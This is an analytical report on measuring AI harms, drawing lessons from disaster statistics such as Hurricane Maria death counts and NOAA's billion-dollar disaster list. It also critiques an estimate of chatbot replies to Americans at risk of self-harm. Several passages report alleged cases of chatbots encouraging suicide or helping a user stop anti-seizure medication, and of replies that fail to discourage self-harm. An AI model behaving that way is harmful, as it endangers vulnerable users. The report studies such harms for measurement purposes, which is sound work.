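The hazard code fits well, since UNDRR defines social engineering as persuading a target to reveal information or perform an action for illegitimate reasons. But the code would be the same if the caller had imitated the voice without AI. An analyst would need a separate field for AI's role to find out how much fraud involves cloned voices. IFRC (2026), the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, already has a term that could help, "AI-generated fake content", which it defines to include deceptive audio.

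GMF is a poor fit because the voice software did what the criminal wanted. Some coders might list weak safeguards as a potential failure, while others would leave the field empty. A tracker that used only GMF could easily undercount misuse, which causes a lot of harm.

Coders could reasonably disagree about other entries. One might name the criminal as the entity that caused the harm, and another the AI system that produced the voice. The father's distress has its own category in MIT's expanded list of harms but not in the ten categories based on CSET's. A count of psychological harm could therefore rise just because a tracker changed schemes.

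### How far coders agree

Little published evidence shows whether people apply these schemes consistently. No figure for agreement between raters seems to be publicly available for CSET's framework, GMF or the two MIT taxonomies. MIT compares its language model's harm ratings with those of experts, but gives no figure and refers to a forthcoming article. Even if the model agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other, it isn't very reliable if the experts often disagree.

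The study of incidents involving children measured agreement at 0.73, but it used its own coding, so that figure doesn't apply to these schemes.

Trackers should publish a measure that corrects for chance, because raw percentages can be very misleading. One common measure, Cohen's kappa, is:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders read the same 100 incidents and each labels ten as fraud, but only three incidents get that label from both. They also agree that 83 are not fraud, so their observed agreement is 86%. Chance alone would produce about 82%, because both coders label most incidents as not fraud. Kappa is therefore 0.04 divided by 0.18, or about 0.22, which is poor.

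Both coders would also report ten frauds, so matching totals from two trackers are weak evidence that the trackers classify events the same way. The disagreement would appear only when somebody compared individual records, for example to find out which kinds of people lose money to fraud.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue 487 events involving AI agents in *The Agent Incident Registry*, which gives an idea of how much disputed labels can matter. They report no agreement statistic because their second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels, but they flagged 113 records in which the AI's causal role was debatable. Among the records coded as actions by an agent, 33% involved harm that had occurred. Reassigning the disputed records could lower that share to 27% or raise it to 42%.

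### One standard or several

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, argue for a single standard. They found that AIID and the AIAAIC repository had largely incompatible fields. AIAAIC recorded sectors and countries but not the affected parties, while AIID recorded the affected parties but not sectors or countries. Neither had a field for the cause or the overall severity of an incident. The schema they propose adds both and has separate fields for eight kinds of harm, including physical, psychological and economic harm.

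AIID's maintainers, by contrast, host several taxonomies because they think reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues largely support this approach. They think several taxonomies can coexist if they answer different questions, but that countries will eventually have to reconcile their definitions of an incident because legal duties depend on them.

Agarwal and Nene have the stronger case on fields, because if one country records financial losses and another doesn't, no later analysis can make their figures comparable. AIID's position on categories is more convincing, though. Even Agarwal and Nene propose special categories for telecommunications, energy and similar infrastructure alongside their general schema, because they think a general taxonomy would miss important details. A standard set of fields can include broad categories for everyone and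 finer ones for specialists.

Disaster agencies haven't settled on a single set of categories. IFRC GO's *Taxonomy*, a reference page for the Red Cross emergency platform, lists codes from the UN profiles, EM-DAT and GLIDE, which has only 24 hazard codes. Officials in the Maldives used the UN profiles to map local hazard terms to international ones, which let them compare local hazards with disaster statistics while people kept using familiar words.

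Separate fields for hazard, cause and harm would reduce many of these disputes. Agarwal and Nene object, for example, that AIAAIC lists smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre as an AI incident, although no AI application produced it. With separate fields, a database can keep the case, and users can decide whether to count it.

| Field | Voice-clone fraud | Data centre smog | Fatal driverless car crash |
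|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Social engineering, TL0107 | Air pollution (point source), EN0102 | Road traffic accident, TL0405 |
| AI's role as a cause | A person used it to deceive | None directly; the turbines served an AI company's data centre | It was driving |
| Harm | Loss of $15,000 | Environmental damage, amount unknown | One death |

The same records would let a transport ministry count all fatal crashes, a consumer agency add up the money lost to AI-assisted fraud, and an analyst who agreed with Agarwal and Nene leave out the smog. CSET's categories could fill the harm field, while MIT's causal taxonomy and GMF could add detail about the cause.

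Kumar and colleagues already record causal role separately from outcome. They use four roles: the agent acted, the AI was a target, a person acted on the AI's output, or someone only elicited a response in a test. Because they exclude deepfakes, they have no role for a person who deliberately uses AI to deceive someone. A general tracker would need to add one.

A tracker could store more than one label for a disputed case, each with the coder's name and the version of the scheme. It would have to designate one label as the default for official statistics. Otherwise, users could choose whichever labels gave the most convenient total. Recording the version matters because technical categories become outdated quickly. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of methods from before transformers. Trackers will have to revise these categories,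 and they should publish a concordance table each time.

Even with separate fields, a coder needs a rule for when to enter AI in the cause field. If a car's software fails to brake and the person supervising it is looking at a phone, the crash has at least two causes. Two countries using identical forms could still report different numbers of AI-related deaths if one counts every contributing cause and the other counts only the main one.

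## Hurricane Maria and the attribution of deaths

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico, a US territory in the Caribbean, on 20 September 2017. For months the government put the death toll at 64. In August 2018 the governor raised it to 2,975, according to Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018). The figure rose because the government had replaced a count of death certificates with a statistical estimate. A Harvard-led household survey had put the toll at 4,645.

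### Direct and indirect deaths

A *direct* death is caused by the physical force of a disaster, such as a drowning or a fatal blow from flying debris. An *indirect* death results from unsafe or unhealthy conditions around the time of the disaster, as when a kidney patient dies because a power cut has closed the dialysis clinic. The National Academies' *A Framework for Assessing Mortality and Morbidity After Large-Scale Disasters* (2020) adds *partially attributable* deaths, where the disaster more likely than not contributed to the death but nobody can definitively establish the link. One of its examples is the suicide of someone who already had a mental illness.

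Maria created the conditions for many indirect deaths. The Harvard-led survey *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) found that the average household went 84 days without electricity between the hurricane and the end of 2017. About 14% of households had trouble getting medicines.

### The count of 64 from death certificates

The official toll included only deaths recorded as hurricane-related on the death certificate. The island's forensic institute had to confirm each one, which meant bringing the body to San Juan or sending a medical examiner to where it was.

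The government later commissioned George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*. The reviewers interviewed 26 people involved in certifying and registering deaths, and found that most doctors had no formal training in filling out death certificates. Some doctors were reluctant to link a death to the hurricane because the judgement seemed subjective or they feared liability.

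Caution in attributing deaths to the storm is understandable. If a man has a heart attack a week later, a doctor can't easily tell whether stress from the storm caused it or he would have had it anyway. The reviewers concluded that the rules in use counted only direct deaths. *Modeling Excess Deaths After a Natural Disaster with Application to Hurricane Maria* (Rivera and Rolke, 2019) describes the official count of 64 as including indirect deaths too, but there can't have been many of them.

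Statistical estimates cannot fully replace death certificates, because a family's eligibility for federal disaster aid can depend on whether the authorities attribute a particular death to the disaster.

### The estimate of 2,975 excess deaths

Excess deaths are the deaths observed in a period minus the deaths expected had the disaster not happened. Calculating them doesn't require deciding why any particular person died.

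Suppose an island of one million people normally has eight deaths a year per 1,000 residents, so we would expect 4,000 deaths over six months. A storm strikes, and the registry records 4,400 deaths in the next six months, an excess of 400. But if 100,000 people left just after the storm, the expected number should be lower because fewer people remained on the island.

| Assumption about the population | Expected deaths | Observed deaths | Excess deaths |
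|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody left | 4,000 | 4,400 | 400 |
| 100,000 left, with half the usual death rate | 3,800 | 4,400 | 600 |
| 100,000 left, with the usual death rate | 3,600 | 4,400 | 800 |

The excess doubles between the top and bottom rows, although the death records are identical.

The George Washington University researchers used the same subtraction with a more detailed model:

1. They took the deaths registered each month from July 2010 to August 2017.
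2. They estimated how death rates varied with age, sex, season and the level of development of each municipality, and how they were changing over time.
3. They estimated how many people remained on the island in each month after the storm.
4. They applied the expected death rates to that population, which gave 13,633 expected deaths from September 2017 to February 2018.
5. They subtracted this from the 16,608 deaths on the register.

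The result was 2,975 excess deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 2,658 to 3,290.

### How people who left changed the estimate

The researchers also ran the model assuming that the population had followed its earlier trend. *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the study, reported only 1,191 excess deaths under this "census scenario", with an interval of 836 to 1,544. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the university had publicised only the larger number.

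The researchers had good reason to prefer the scenario that allowed for people leaving. They estimated that the population fell by about 8% between mid-September and mid-February, so the census scenario's estimate of deaths is almost certainly too low.

However, the higher estimate may be too high. The two results imply 15,417 expected deaths without the exodus and 13,633 with it, a fall of about 12%. Expected deaths would fall by more than the population only if the people who left were more likely to die than those who stayed. That could be true if many sick people left for treatment, but Kishore and colleagues found that people who moved out of their homes because of the hurricane were mostly young.

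Rivera and Rolke criticised the estimate on similar grounds. They report that an error inflated it by more than 300 deaths, and that its figures for people who had left by December were twice their own. They used airline data, which showed 145,623 more passengers leaving than arriving between September and January. In January, about 70,000 more people arrived than left.

Their own model gave 1,318 excess deaths by the end of December. They found no excess in January or February, but note that the storm may still have caused fewer deaths in those months than the model could detect.

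The island's death register also omits people who left and died elsewhere, such as in Florida. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that researchers found that, from October 2017 to March 2018, mortality among people of Puerto Rican origin in the United States was 3.7% higher than in preceding years, equivalent to 514 additional deaths. Adding all 514 to the island's toll would assume that the hurricane caused the whole increase.

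Two methods can make the choice of expected deaths less arbitrary. *Excess deaths and Hurricane María* (2020) also compared predicted and actual deaths for the months of 2017 before the storm. The hurricane can't have caused any excess in those months, so the gaps show the model's usual error. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* describes combining 16 forecasting models so that the result depends less on any one of them.

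### The survey estimate of 4,645

Kishore and colleagues didn't have the government's death records, because officials had stopped sharing them in December 2017 and refused the team's request. In early 2018, interviewers visited 3,299 randomly chosen households with 9,522 members and asked who had died in 2017, when and why. The households reported 18 deaths before the hurricane and 38 between the hurricane and the end of that December.

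The 38 deaths correspond to an annual rate of 14.3 per 1,000 people, 62% higher than the official rate for the same months of 2016. At the 2016 rate, the sample would have had about 23 deaths, so the excess was about 15. Scaling this up to the whole island gave an estimate of 4,645 excess deaths.

The published interval of 793 to 8,498 excess deaths is so wide because each death in the sample represented about 320 on the island. If the true average for a sample of this size were 38 deaths, chance alone could easily produce anything from 26 to 50. Subtracting the expected deaths from those two figures and scaling up gives the published interval.

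The total also depends on the population used for scaling. The published figure matches a population of about 3.03 million, the survey's own estimate. The official 2016 figure of 3.41 million would have given about 5,200 deaths.

The Cato commentary argued that 15 deaths in a sample can't plausibly become an estimate of 4,645. Scaling up from a sample is normal, but the objection is fair as a criticism of headlines that gave the central figure without the interval. The team chose a sample size that could detect a 50% rise in the death rate, though measuring the rise precisely would have needed many more households.

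The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because no one was left in their households to interview. A rough correction for this raised the estimate to 5,740 deaths.

| Method | Period | Deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death certificates | Toll as of December 2017 | 64 | None |
| Household survey | 20 September to 31 December | 4,645 | 793–8,498 |
| Household survey, corrected for people living alone | 20 September to 31 December | 5,740 | 1,506–9,889 |
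| Rivera and Rolke's model | 20 September to 31 December | 1,318 | 1,069–1,568 |
| George Washington University's model | September to December | 2,098 | 1,872–2,315 |
| George Washington University's model | September to February | 2,975 | 2,658–3,290 |
| The same model, census scenario | September to February | 1,191 | 836–1,544 |

The famous figures of 2,975 and 4,645 cover different periods. For roughly the same months, both models' results fall within the survey's interval. But the two models' intervals don't overlap, although both teams used the same death register. A confidence interval accounts for chance but usually not for uncertainty about assumptions, such as how many people had left the island. All the estimates are far above 64, and even the lowest bound in the table is 12 times as high.

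### A chatbot death in court

Existing AI trackers attribute harm case by case, as Puerto Rico's doctors did, but with a much lower standard of proof. AIID accepts documented allegations, and the OECD's definition of an AI incident includes indirect harm. By contrast, American civil courts generally require claimants to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, in federal court in Florida after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide at 14. According to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026), Garcia alleged that he killed himself shortly after a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character encouraged him. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that he had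 also been struggling with his mental health.

The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, so the settlement left causation undecided.

AIID and the OECD can still count the death as an incident, but it would not appear on a list of deaths that a court had attributed to AI.

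More evidence would help in such cases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes, from how developers trained a system to the situation in which somebody used it. It argues that investigators need activity logs and system documentation, which public databases usually lack. The framework is for AI agents, but the same kinds of evidence matter for chatbots. Even with a complete log of what a chatbot wrote to a teenager, investigators could not know what he would have done without the chatbot, so "partially attributable" may be the strongest description such a case can support.

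Some alleged harms have a clearer physical mechanism. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped her reduce her daily dose of anti-seizure medication to zero before she died. No court has tested the claim (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). Medical evidence might show whether stopping the drug caused her death, but the court would still have to consider whether she would have stopped taking it without ChatGPT.

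More cases may reach a verdict. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes one of 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. The number of suits is a poor measure of deaths, though, because it also depends on whether families know about the chatbot, can find a lawyer and want to sue.

### When an excess would be visible

Researchers could avoid judging individual cases by looking for excess deaths linked to AI. The more common the harm already is, the larger the excess must be for them to detect it. If a country expects E cases a year and they occur independently, the actual number will usually fall within about 2√E of E. The following cases are invented.

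| Harm | Expected cases a year | Usual variation | Extra cases caused by AI | Would the excess be visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 5,000 | ±140 | 50 | No |
| Suicide | 5,000 | ±140 | 500 | Probably |
| A rare medication error | 4 | ±4 | 20 | Yes |
| Fraud accusations by a benefits agency | 1,000 | ±60 | 1,500 | Yes |

This is a best case because it assumes that researchers know the expected number exactly. If their forecast for suicides were off by 3%, the error would be 150 deaths, three times the 50 they were looking for.

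A disaster's effect on suicide may need to be large to be clearly detectable in death counts. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) compared suicides in Puerto Rico in roughly the six months after the storm with those in the same months a year earlier. Suicides rose from 104 to 142. Allowing for the change in population, the risk rose by 41%, but the interval ran from 9% to 82%, so the size of the effect was very uncertain even though the storm affected the whole island.

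Maria also struck on a known date, whereas people adopt chatbots gradually and for many reasons. Sudden changes offer the best opportunities for comparison, such as when a benefits agency introduces a model on a particular day or a chatbot company bars users under 18. Researchers could then compare the affected group before and after the change, and also with a similar unaffected group.

A population comparison measures the net effect. If a chatbot contributed to 50 suicides and helped to prevent 50 others, the comparison would show no excess deaths. That result might matter to a health ministry, but the chatbot would still have harmed people.

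### What victims can and cannot report

A survey can find harms that no journalist or official heard about. It works best when people know that the harm happened, as they do when someone in their household dies. People are less reliable about causes. In Puerto Rico, respondents blamed delayed or prevented medical care for about a third of the deaths after the storm, and the researchers couldn't validate those answers.

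People harmed by AI often know even less about the cause. A woman who lost money after a call from someone posing as her grandson knows how much she sent, but may not know whether software cloned his voice or a person imitated it. Someone who finds a sexual deepfake of themselves knows the image is fake, but rarely knows which tool produced it. A rejected job applicant may not know that an algorithm was involved, and cannot tell from one rejection whether it was discriminatory.

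A questionnaire should therefore ask about what people can observe, such as lost money or a fake image, before it asks whether AI was involved, and it should allow "don't know" as an answer to the AI question. Otherwise, a year of heavy news coverage could lead more people to blame AI for the same harms.

Surveys are also poor at finding rare harms. If a harm affects one person in 10,000 each year, a random sample of 10,000 people would include one victim on average, and none about 37% of the time. A household survey would be nearly useless for counting chatbot-related deaths, though it might be the best method available for scams and deepfakes.

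### Grades of attribution

An AI tracker could grade each record so that it can include allegations without presenting them as facts. The following scale combines the "more likely than not" test in the National Academies' framework with the stricter findings of courts and coroners.

| Grade | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged | A credible source claims that the system contributed, but nobody independent has weighed the evidence | The death of Sewell Setzer |
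| Contributory | An independent reviewer with access to the main evidence finds that the system more likely than not contributed | An invented hospital review of a wrong dose that software suggested and a nurse failed to notice |
| Established | A court, coroner or official investigation finds that the harm would not have happened as it did without the system | An invented inquiry that traces a fatal crash to a car's driving software |

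Each grade should come with its date, the name of whoever made the finding and the evidence they used. The tracker would also need a label for claims that an investigation has rejected, or those claims would remain "alleged". Estimates of excess deaths belong in a separate table, because they don't identify individual cases and adding them to the records would count some deaths twice.

A serious objection is that companies and governments would quote only the established cases. That would repeat the mistake behind the figure of 64 deaths, which was far too low because a strict rule was applied to each death. Publishing the totals for every grade together would make the mistake harder to repeat, although a journalist or minister could still pick the most convenient one.

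The established cases would also be a biased sample. Courts can easily confirm that a legal citation is false, while a lawsuit over a suicide may end in a settlement without a ruling. Countries differ in how often they hold inquests and how easily people can sue, so one country could have more established cases because its institutions investigate more. The combined total of contributory and established cases might be somewhat better for comparing countries, but only if reviewers everywhere had similar access to evidence.

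Companies could influence the grades by withholding that evidence, since a reviewer may have to leave a case as "alleged" if the developer refuses to release its logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep relevant information and give it to investigators on request. A tracker could record whether anyone had asked for the logs and how the company had responded, so that users could tell whether a claim remained unconfirmed because nobody had requested the evidence or because the company had withheld it.

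Reviewers may also disagree or avoid difficult judgements, as some doctors did in Puerto Rico. Kumar and colleagues found many disputed causal roles in their registry, so borderline cases would probably be common. Trackers should therefore publish how closely reviewers agree on the grades.

The scale also mixes how strong the evidence is with how much the system contributed to the harm. A court might establish with little doubt that a chatbot played a small part in a death, while someone might allege on weak evidence that it was the only cause. A separate field could record whether the system was the main cause or one of several. This would make the records more precise, but it would add another judgement on which coders could disagree.

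Grades also take time to become final. Suppose 100 alleged deaths occur in each of two years, and investigations eventually establish AI's part in 30 from each year. If investigators have so far finished only five of those 30 newer cases, established deaths will appear to have fallen from 30 to five. Trackers should therefore compare cases at the same age, for example by using the grade each one had two years after the death.

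## Chatbots and self-harm, an estimate adjusted for use

Even a perfectly graded list of deaths linked to chatbots would not show whether chatbots were becoming safer, because it would leave out how much people used them. Mengesha and colleagues adjusted for use when they estimated how often chatbots reply badly to Americans at risk of self-harm. Disaster researchers similarly adjust past losses for growth in prices, population and wealth, which they call normalisation. A well-known American list of expensive disasters shows why the adjustment matters and how easily it can go wrong.

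### The billion-dollar list

In the late 1990s, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began publishing a list of weather disasters that each caused at least $1 billion in damage. Climate Central's *Mid-2026 Update* (2026) gives an average of about three such disasters a year in the 1980s and 20 a year in 2016–2025.

The list adjusts for consumer price inflation but not for growth in population or wealth. Suppose a storm does $600 million of damage to a stretch of coast. Forty years later, when the same coast has twice as many houses, an identical storm does $1.2 billion of damage at constant prices and is included in the list, although the first storm was not.

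Muller, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States*, show how normalisation corrects for this. Hurricane Alicia did $3 billion of damage in Texas in 1983. To estimate what it would have cost in 2022, they multiplied that figure by three factors:

- 2.48 for inflation;
- 2.07 for the growth in real wealth per person across the country;
- 1.87 for the growth in population in the two counties that took the strongest winds.

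The result is $28.8 billion, compared with $7.4 billion when adjusting for inflation alone. The population of the two counties grew by 87%, twice the national rate, so adjusting for national population growth would have given too low a figure.

Muller and colleagues conclude that hurricane damage has risen mainly because of inflation, wealth, coastal population and replacement costs. They decline to fit a trend to their normalised losses because the early damage figures came from a changing mixture of Red Cross, insurance and press reports. Normalisation adjusts for exposure but can't correct for inconsistent records. Specialists still disagree about the trend, since several studies found none but a method based on the area each storm destroys shows an increase.

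### How one threshold produced two opposite trends

The dispute over the billion-dollar list became political because presidents and federal agencies cited it as evidence of climate change. Pielke (2024), in *Scientific integrity and U.S. “Billion Dollar Disasters”*, accepts that human-caused climate change is real and important, but argues that a count of economic losses can't show it. He also calculated that the average loss per listed disaster, as a share of GDP, had fallen by about 80% since 1980.

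The threshold can cause both a rising count and a falling average. In an invented example, the same three storms strike in two different years. The economy doubles in size between those years, and each storm does the same damage relative to the economy both times.

| | Year 1, GDP of $10 trillion | Year 2, GDP of $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Storm costing 0.05% of GDP | $5 billion | $10 billion |
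| Storm costing 0.02% of GDP | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Storm costing 0.008% of GDP | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Storms on the list | 2 | 3 |
| Average loss of a listed storm | 0.035% of GDP | 0.026% of GDP |

Total disaster losses could stay the same relative to the economy even as a newspaper reports that disasters have become 50% more common and an economist replies that the average disaster has become a quarter less costly.

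Fix (2025) makes this objection to the 80% figure in *Roger Pielke Jr.’s Appallingly Bad Analysis of Billion Dollar Disasters*. Pielke had acknowledged that the growing number of small disasters on the list probably explained part of the fall. Fix repeated the analysis with a threshold that rises with the economy, 0.008% of GDP. With that threshold, the average loss showed no trend, but the number of disasters still rose.

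Fix is right about the threshold. The remaining rise could reflect worse weather, but Fix suggests that it could also reflect house prices growing faster than incomes. We can't tell from the list alone which explanation is right.

Pielke's complaint about documentation is harder to answer, and Fix calls it fair. Between the versions Pielke downloaded in December 2022 and July 2023, NOAA added ten past disasters and removed three without explanation. An inflation adjustment should change every loss by the same percentage. Most losses rose by 4.5% to 6%, but nine rose by more, one of them by 145%.

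NOAA announced in May 2025 that it would retire its list of billion-dollar disasters and add nothing after 2024 (*Billion Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters*, 2025). Climate Central, a non-profit research group, took over the list that July and hired Adam Smith, who had been its lead scientist at NOAA. The group counted 23 disasters costing $115 billion in 2025, and its *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* puts the total since 1980 at 453 as of September 2026. The group still adjusts only for prices, but it acknowledges that growing exposure explains part of the increase. It has also been working on losses down to $100 million, which would let analysts apply their own thresholds.

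An AI tracker that recorded only failures harming at least 1,000 people would have the same problem. As a chatbot gained users, each faulty update would reach more of them, so more failures would pass the threshold even if the updates were no worse.

### A fixed form for the question

Mengesha and colleagues first write the question in a set form: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" They adapted the idea from a template doctors use for clinical questions.

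| Part | Meaning | In the chatbot study |
|---|---|---|
| S, subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| O, opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| R, risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it |
| T, timeframe | The period | Calendar years 2024 and 2025 |

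The analyst has to choose a unit to use this form. If the subject were people instead of conversations, someone who had 20 such conversations would count once. If the risk event were a death, the answer would be a tiny fraction of the number of bad replies.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in both periods from the best evidence available, which the framework grades in four tiers.

| Tier | Evidence | Usual confidence |
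|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash reports | High |
| 2 | A combination of partial sources | Medium |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts | Low |
| 4 | None good enough, so the analyst abstains | None |

An analyst should not give an estimate if the experts can't agree or if the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom. The weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure, determines the confidence in the result.

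The direction of the harm rate and the direction of exposure together lead to one of four labels.

| Label | Exposure | Harm rate | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Measures for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the current strategy |

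If the analyst can't establish either direction, the question is labelled "Unclassifiable". The labels don't indicate scale, so "Mitigating" can apply even to a harm whose total is large and growing.

### Rebuilding the chatbot estimate

No public source records how many Americans discuss suicide with chatbots or how the chatbots reply, so the study combined partial sources, which is Tier 2 evidence. The calculation for exposure goes like this:

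1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers filled in the other months with straight lines.
2. About 18% of those users were in the United States.
3. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to about 60%. Scaling up to cover the other platforms gave 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
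4. About 0.15% of users in a given week had a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 51,000 people a week at the start and 365,000 at the end.
5. Counting one conversation per person per week gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The 0.15% figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Raicu notes that the company's chief executive had recently claimed 800 million weekly users. With that many users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people a week worldwide.

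To estimate harm, Mengesha and colleagues multiplied each month's conversations by the share of undesired replies. They put that share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September after OpenAI released GPT-5, and 8% from October after it updated the model. The paper gives only annual totals, but assuming straight-line growth in users reproduces them closely.

| Period | Conversations | Undesired share | Undesired replies |
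|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | about 5.5 million | 60% | about 3.3 million |
| August–September 2025 | about 2.5 million | 20% | about 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | about 4.4 million | 8% | about 0.4 million |
| All of 2025 | about 12 million | about 33% | about 4 million |

Harmful replies therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, and the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%, to about 0.56 times its earlier value. The paper inverts the fraction, giving "3/1.7 = 0.55", but this does not affect its conclusion.

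By the study's own inputs, harmful replies peaked at about 650,000 in July 2025 and fell by about 80% in five months, to about 130,000 in December, roughly the level of January 2024. A minister who read only that the yearly total had risen by two-thirds would not know about this fall. The researchers acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

### Where 58.6% comes from

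The study doesn't simply label the result "Mitigating". It gives that label a weight of 58.6%, with 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating.

To get these weights, the analyst assigns each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means that the true value probably lies between half the estimate and twice the estimate, so harmful replies in 2025 could number from 2 million to 8 million. The study used a factor of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A computer then draws thousands of random values for harm and exposure in each year and calculates the trends for each draw. A change of less than about 5% counts as flat.

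When the published formula is applied to the rounded estimates, exposure rises in practically every draw. The harm rate falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and stays flat in the rest. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82% and treats only the difference, about 68%, as classifiable. It then divides this 68% between Mitigating and Escalating in the ratio of 82 to 14, which gives the published weights to within a percentage point.

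The subtraction is meant as a precaution against applying a confident label when the odds are nearly even, and that caution is sensible. But it makes the weights hard to interpret. A reader could easily take 58.6% as the probability that the harm rate fell, when that probability is above 80% under the study's own assumptions.

The weights also depend heavily on the uncertainty factors, which the researchers describe as rough. Raising the factor for harm from two to three would increase the weight of Unclassifiable from 32% to about 49%. The decimal places suggest much more precision than the inputs can support.

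### What the incident trackers recorded

The researchers also searched the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor for matching events, to set a minimum for the amount of harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching incidents | 2 | 12 |
| Of which individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
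| Estimated harmful replies | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The raw counts rose sixfold in one tracker and almost tenfold in the other, far more than the estimated number of harmful replies did. Removing duplicates and stories about general patterns leaves a threefold rise in both. With numbers this small, that agreement could easily be luck.

The 12 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025 included three reports of safety tests and three composite stories. A language model estimated how many instances of harm each incident involved, and the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two of the composite stories account for nearly all of the increase, and one of them was about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The minimum is therefore not fully independent of the main estimate.

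Mengesha and colleagues say the searches point in the same direction as their estimate. However, under their written procedure the analyst should abstain if either year has fewer than three matches, and the AI Incident Database had two for 2024. The searches made no practical difference to the result, because even 110,025 is a small fraction of 4 million.

### Testing the estimate

The estimate of harm is exposure multiplied by the share of undesired replies, so the harm rate, which is harm divided by exposure, is that same share averaged over the year. If the true figure for users at risk were 0.075% instead of 0.15%, the estimated numbers of conversations and harmful replies would both halve, but the harm rate would still fall from 60% to 33%. The apparent improvement therefore comes entirely from the assumed quality of ChatGPT's replies.

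Those assumptions rest on test scores. In OpenAI's automated evaluation of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the August version of GPT-5 complied with the company's standards 77% of the time and the October version 91%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and it cautions that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million apply those rates to every conversation, so they are probably much too high.

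The change between versions is better supported. The error rate in the test fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%, and OpenAI estimates a 65% drop in real conversations. Both figures come from the company, but they are close.

The earlier improvement, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, is less certain. The study's shares imply that undesired replies fell by 87% between GPT-4o and the October model. Clinicians who compared the two models' replies for OpenAI found a reduction of only 52%. They may have used stricter standards or different conversations. They also disagreed fairly often, reaching the same verdict on 71% to 77% of replies across the mental health topics. If each clinician had marked half the replies as undesirable, they would have agreed on 50% by chance.

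The estimate is also weak because it uses one company's figures to represent the whole market. By late 2025, other chatbots received about 40% of the traffic. Google, whose Gemini was the second largest, had published no comparable figures by May 2026. Character.AI had far fewer users, but they included many teenagers, and its characters tended to agree with users instead of challenging them.

Rough recalculations show how much these assumptions matter.

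| Assumption | Harm rate in 2024 | Harm rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 60% | 33% |
| Half as many users at risk in both years | 60% | 33% |
| Other chatbots did not improve at all | 60% | about 44% |
| The October model was 52% better than GPT-4o, and the August model was halfway between | 60% | about 46% |

The harm rate falls in every row, so the direction seems fairly robust if ChatGPT really improved. But with the clinicians' figure and the same uncertainty factors, Unclassifiable would have a weight of about 64%, and the study could not have called the result Mitigating with any confidence.

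The user numbers look doubtful too. The estimate of 243 million weekly American users nearly equals the 249 million adults who use the internet at all, according to a survey cited elsewhere in the same paper. Children use chatbots as well, but the method probably counts people more than once if they use several chatbots. If more people used several chatbots in 2025 than in 2024, exposure didn't quite triple.

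Exposure may instead have grown by more than a factor of three. A survey by the investment firm Rock Health found that the share of American adults using chatbots for health information doubled in a year, to 32%. If people also became more willing to confide suicidal thoughts to chatbots, the 0.15% measured in October 2025 was too high for early 2024, and the estimate overstates exposure at that time.

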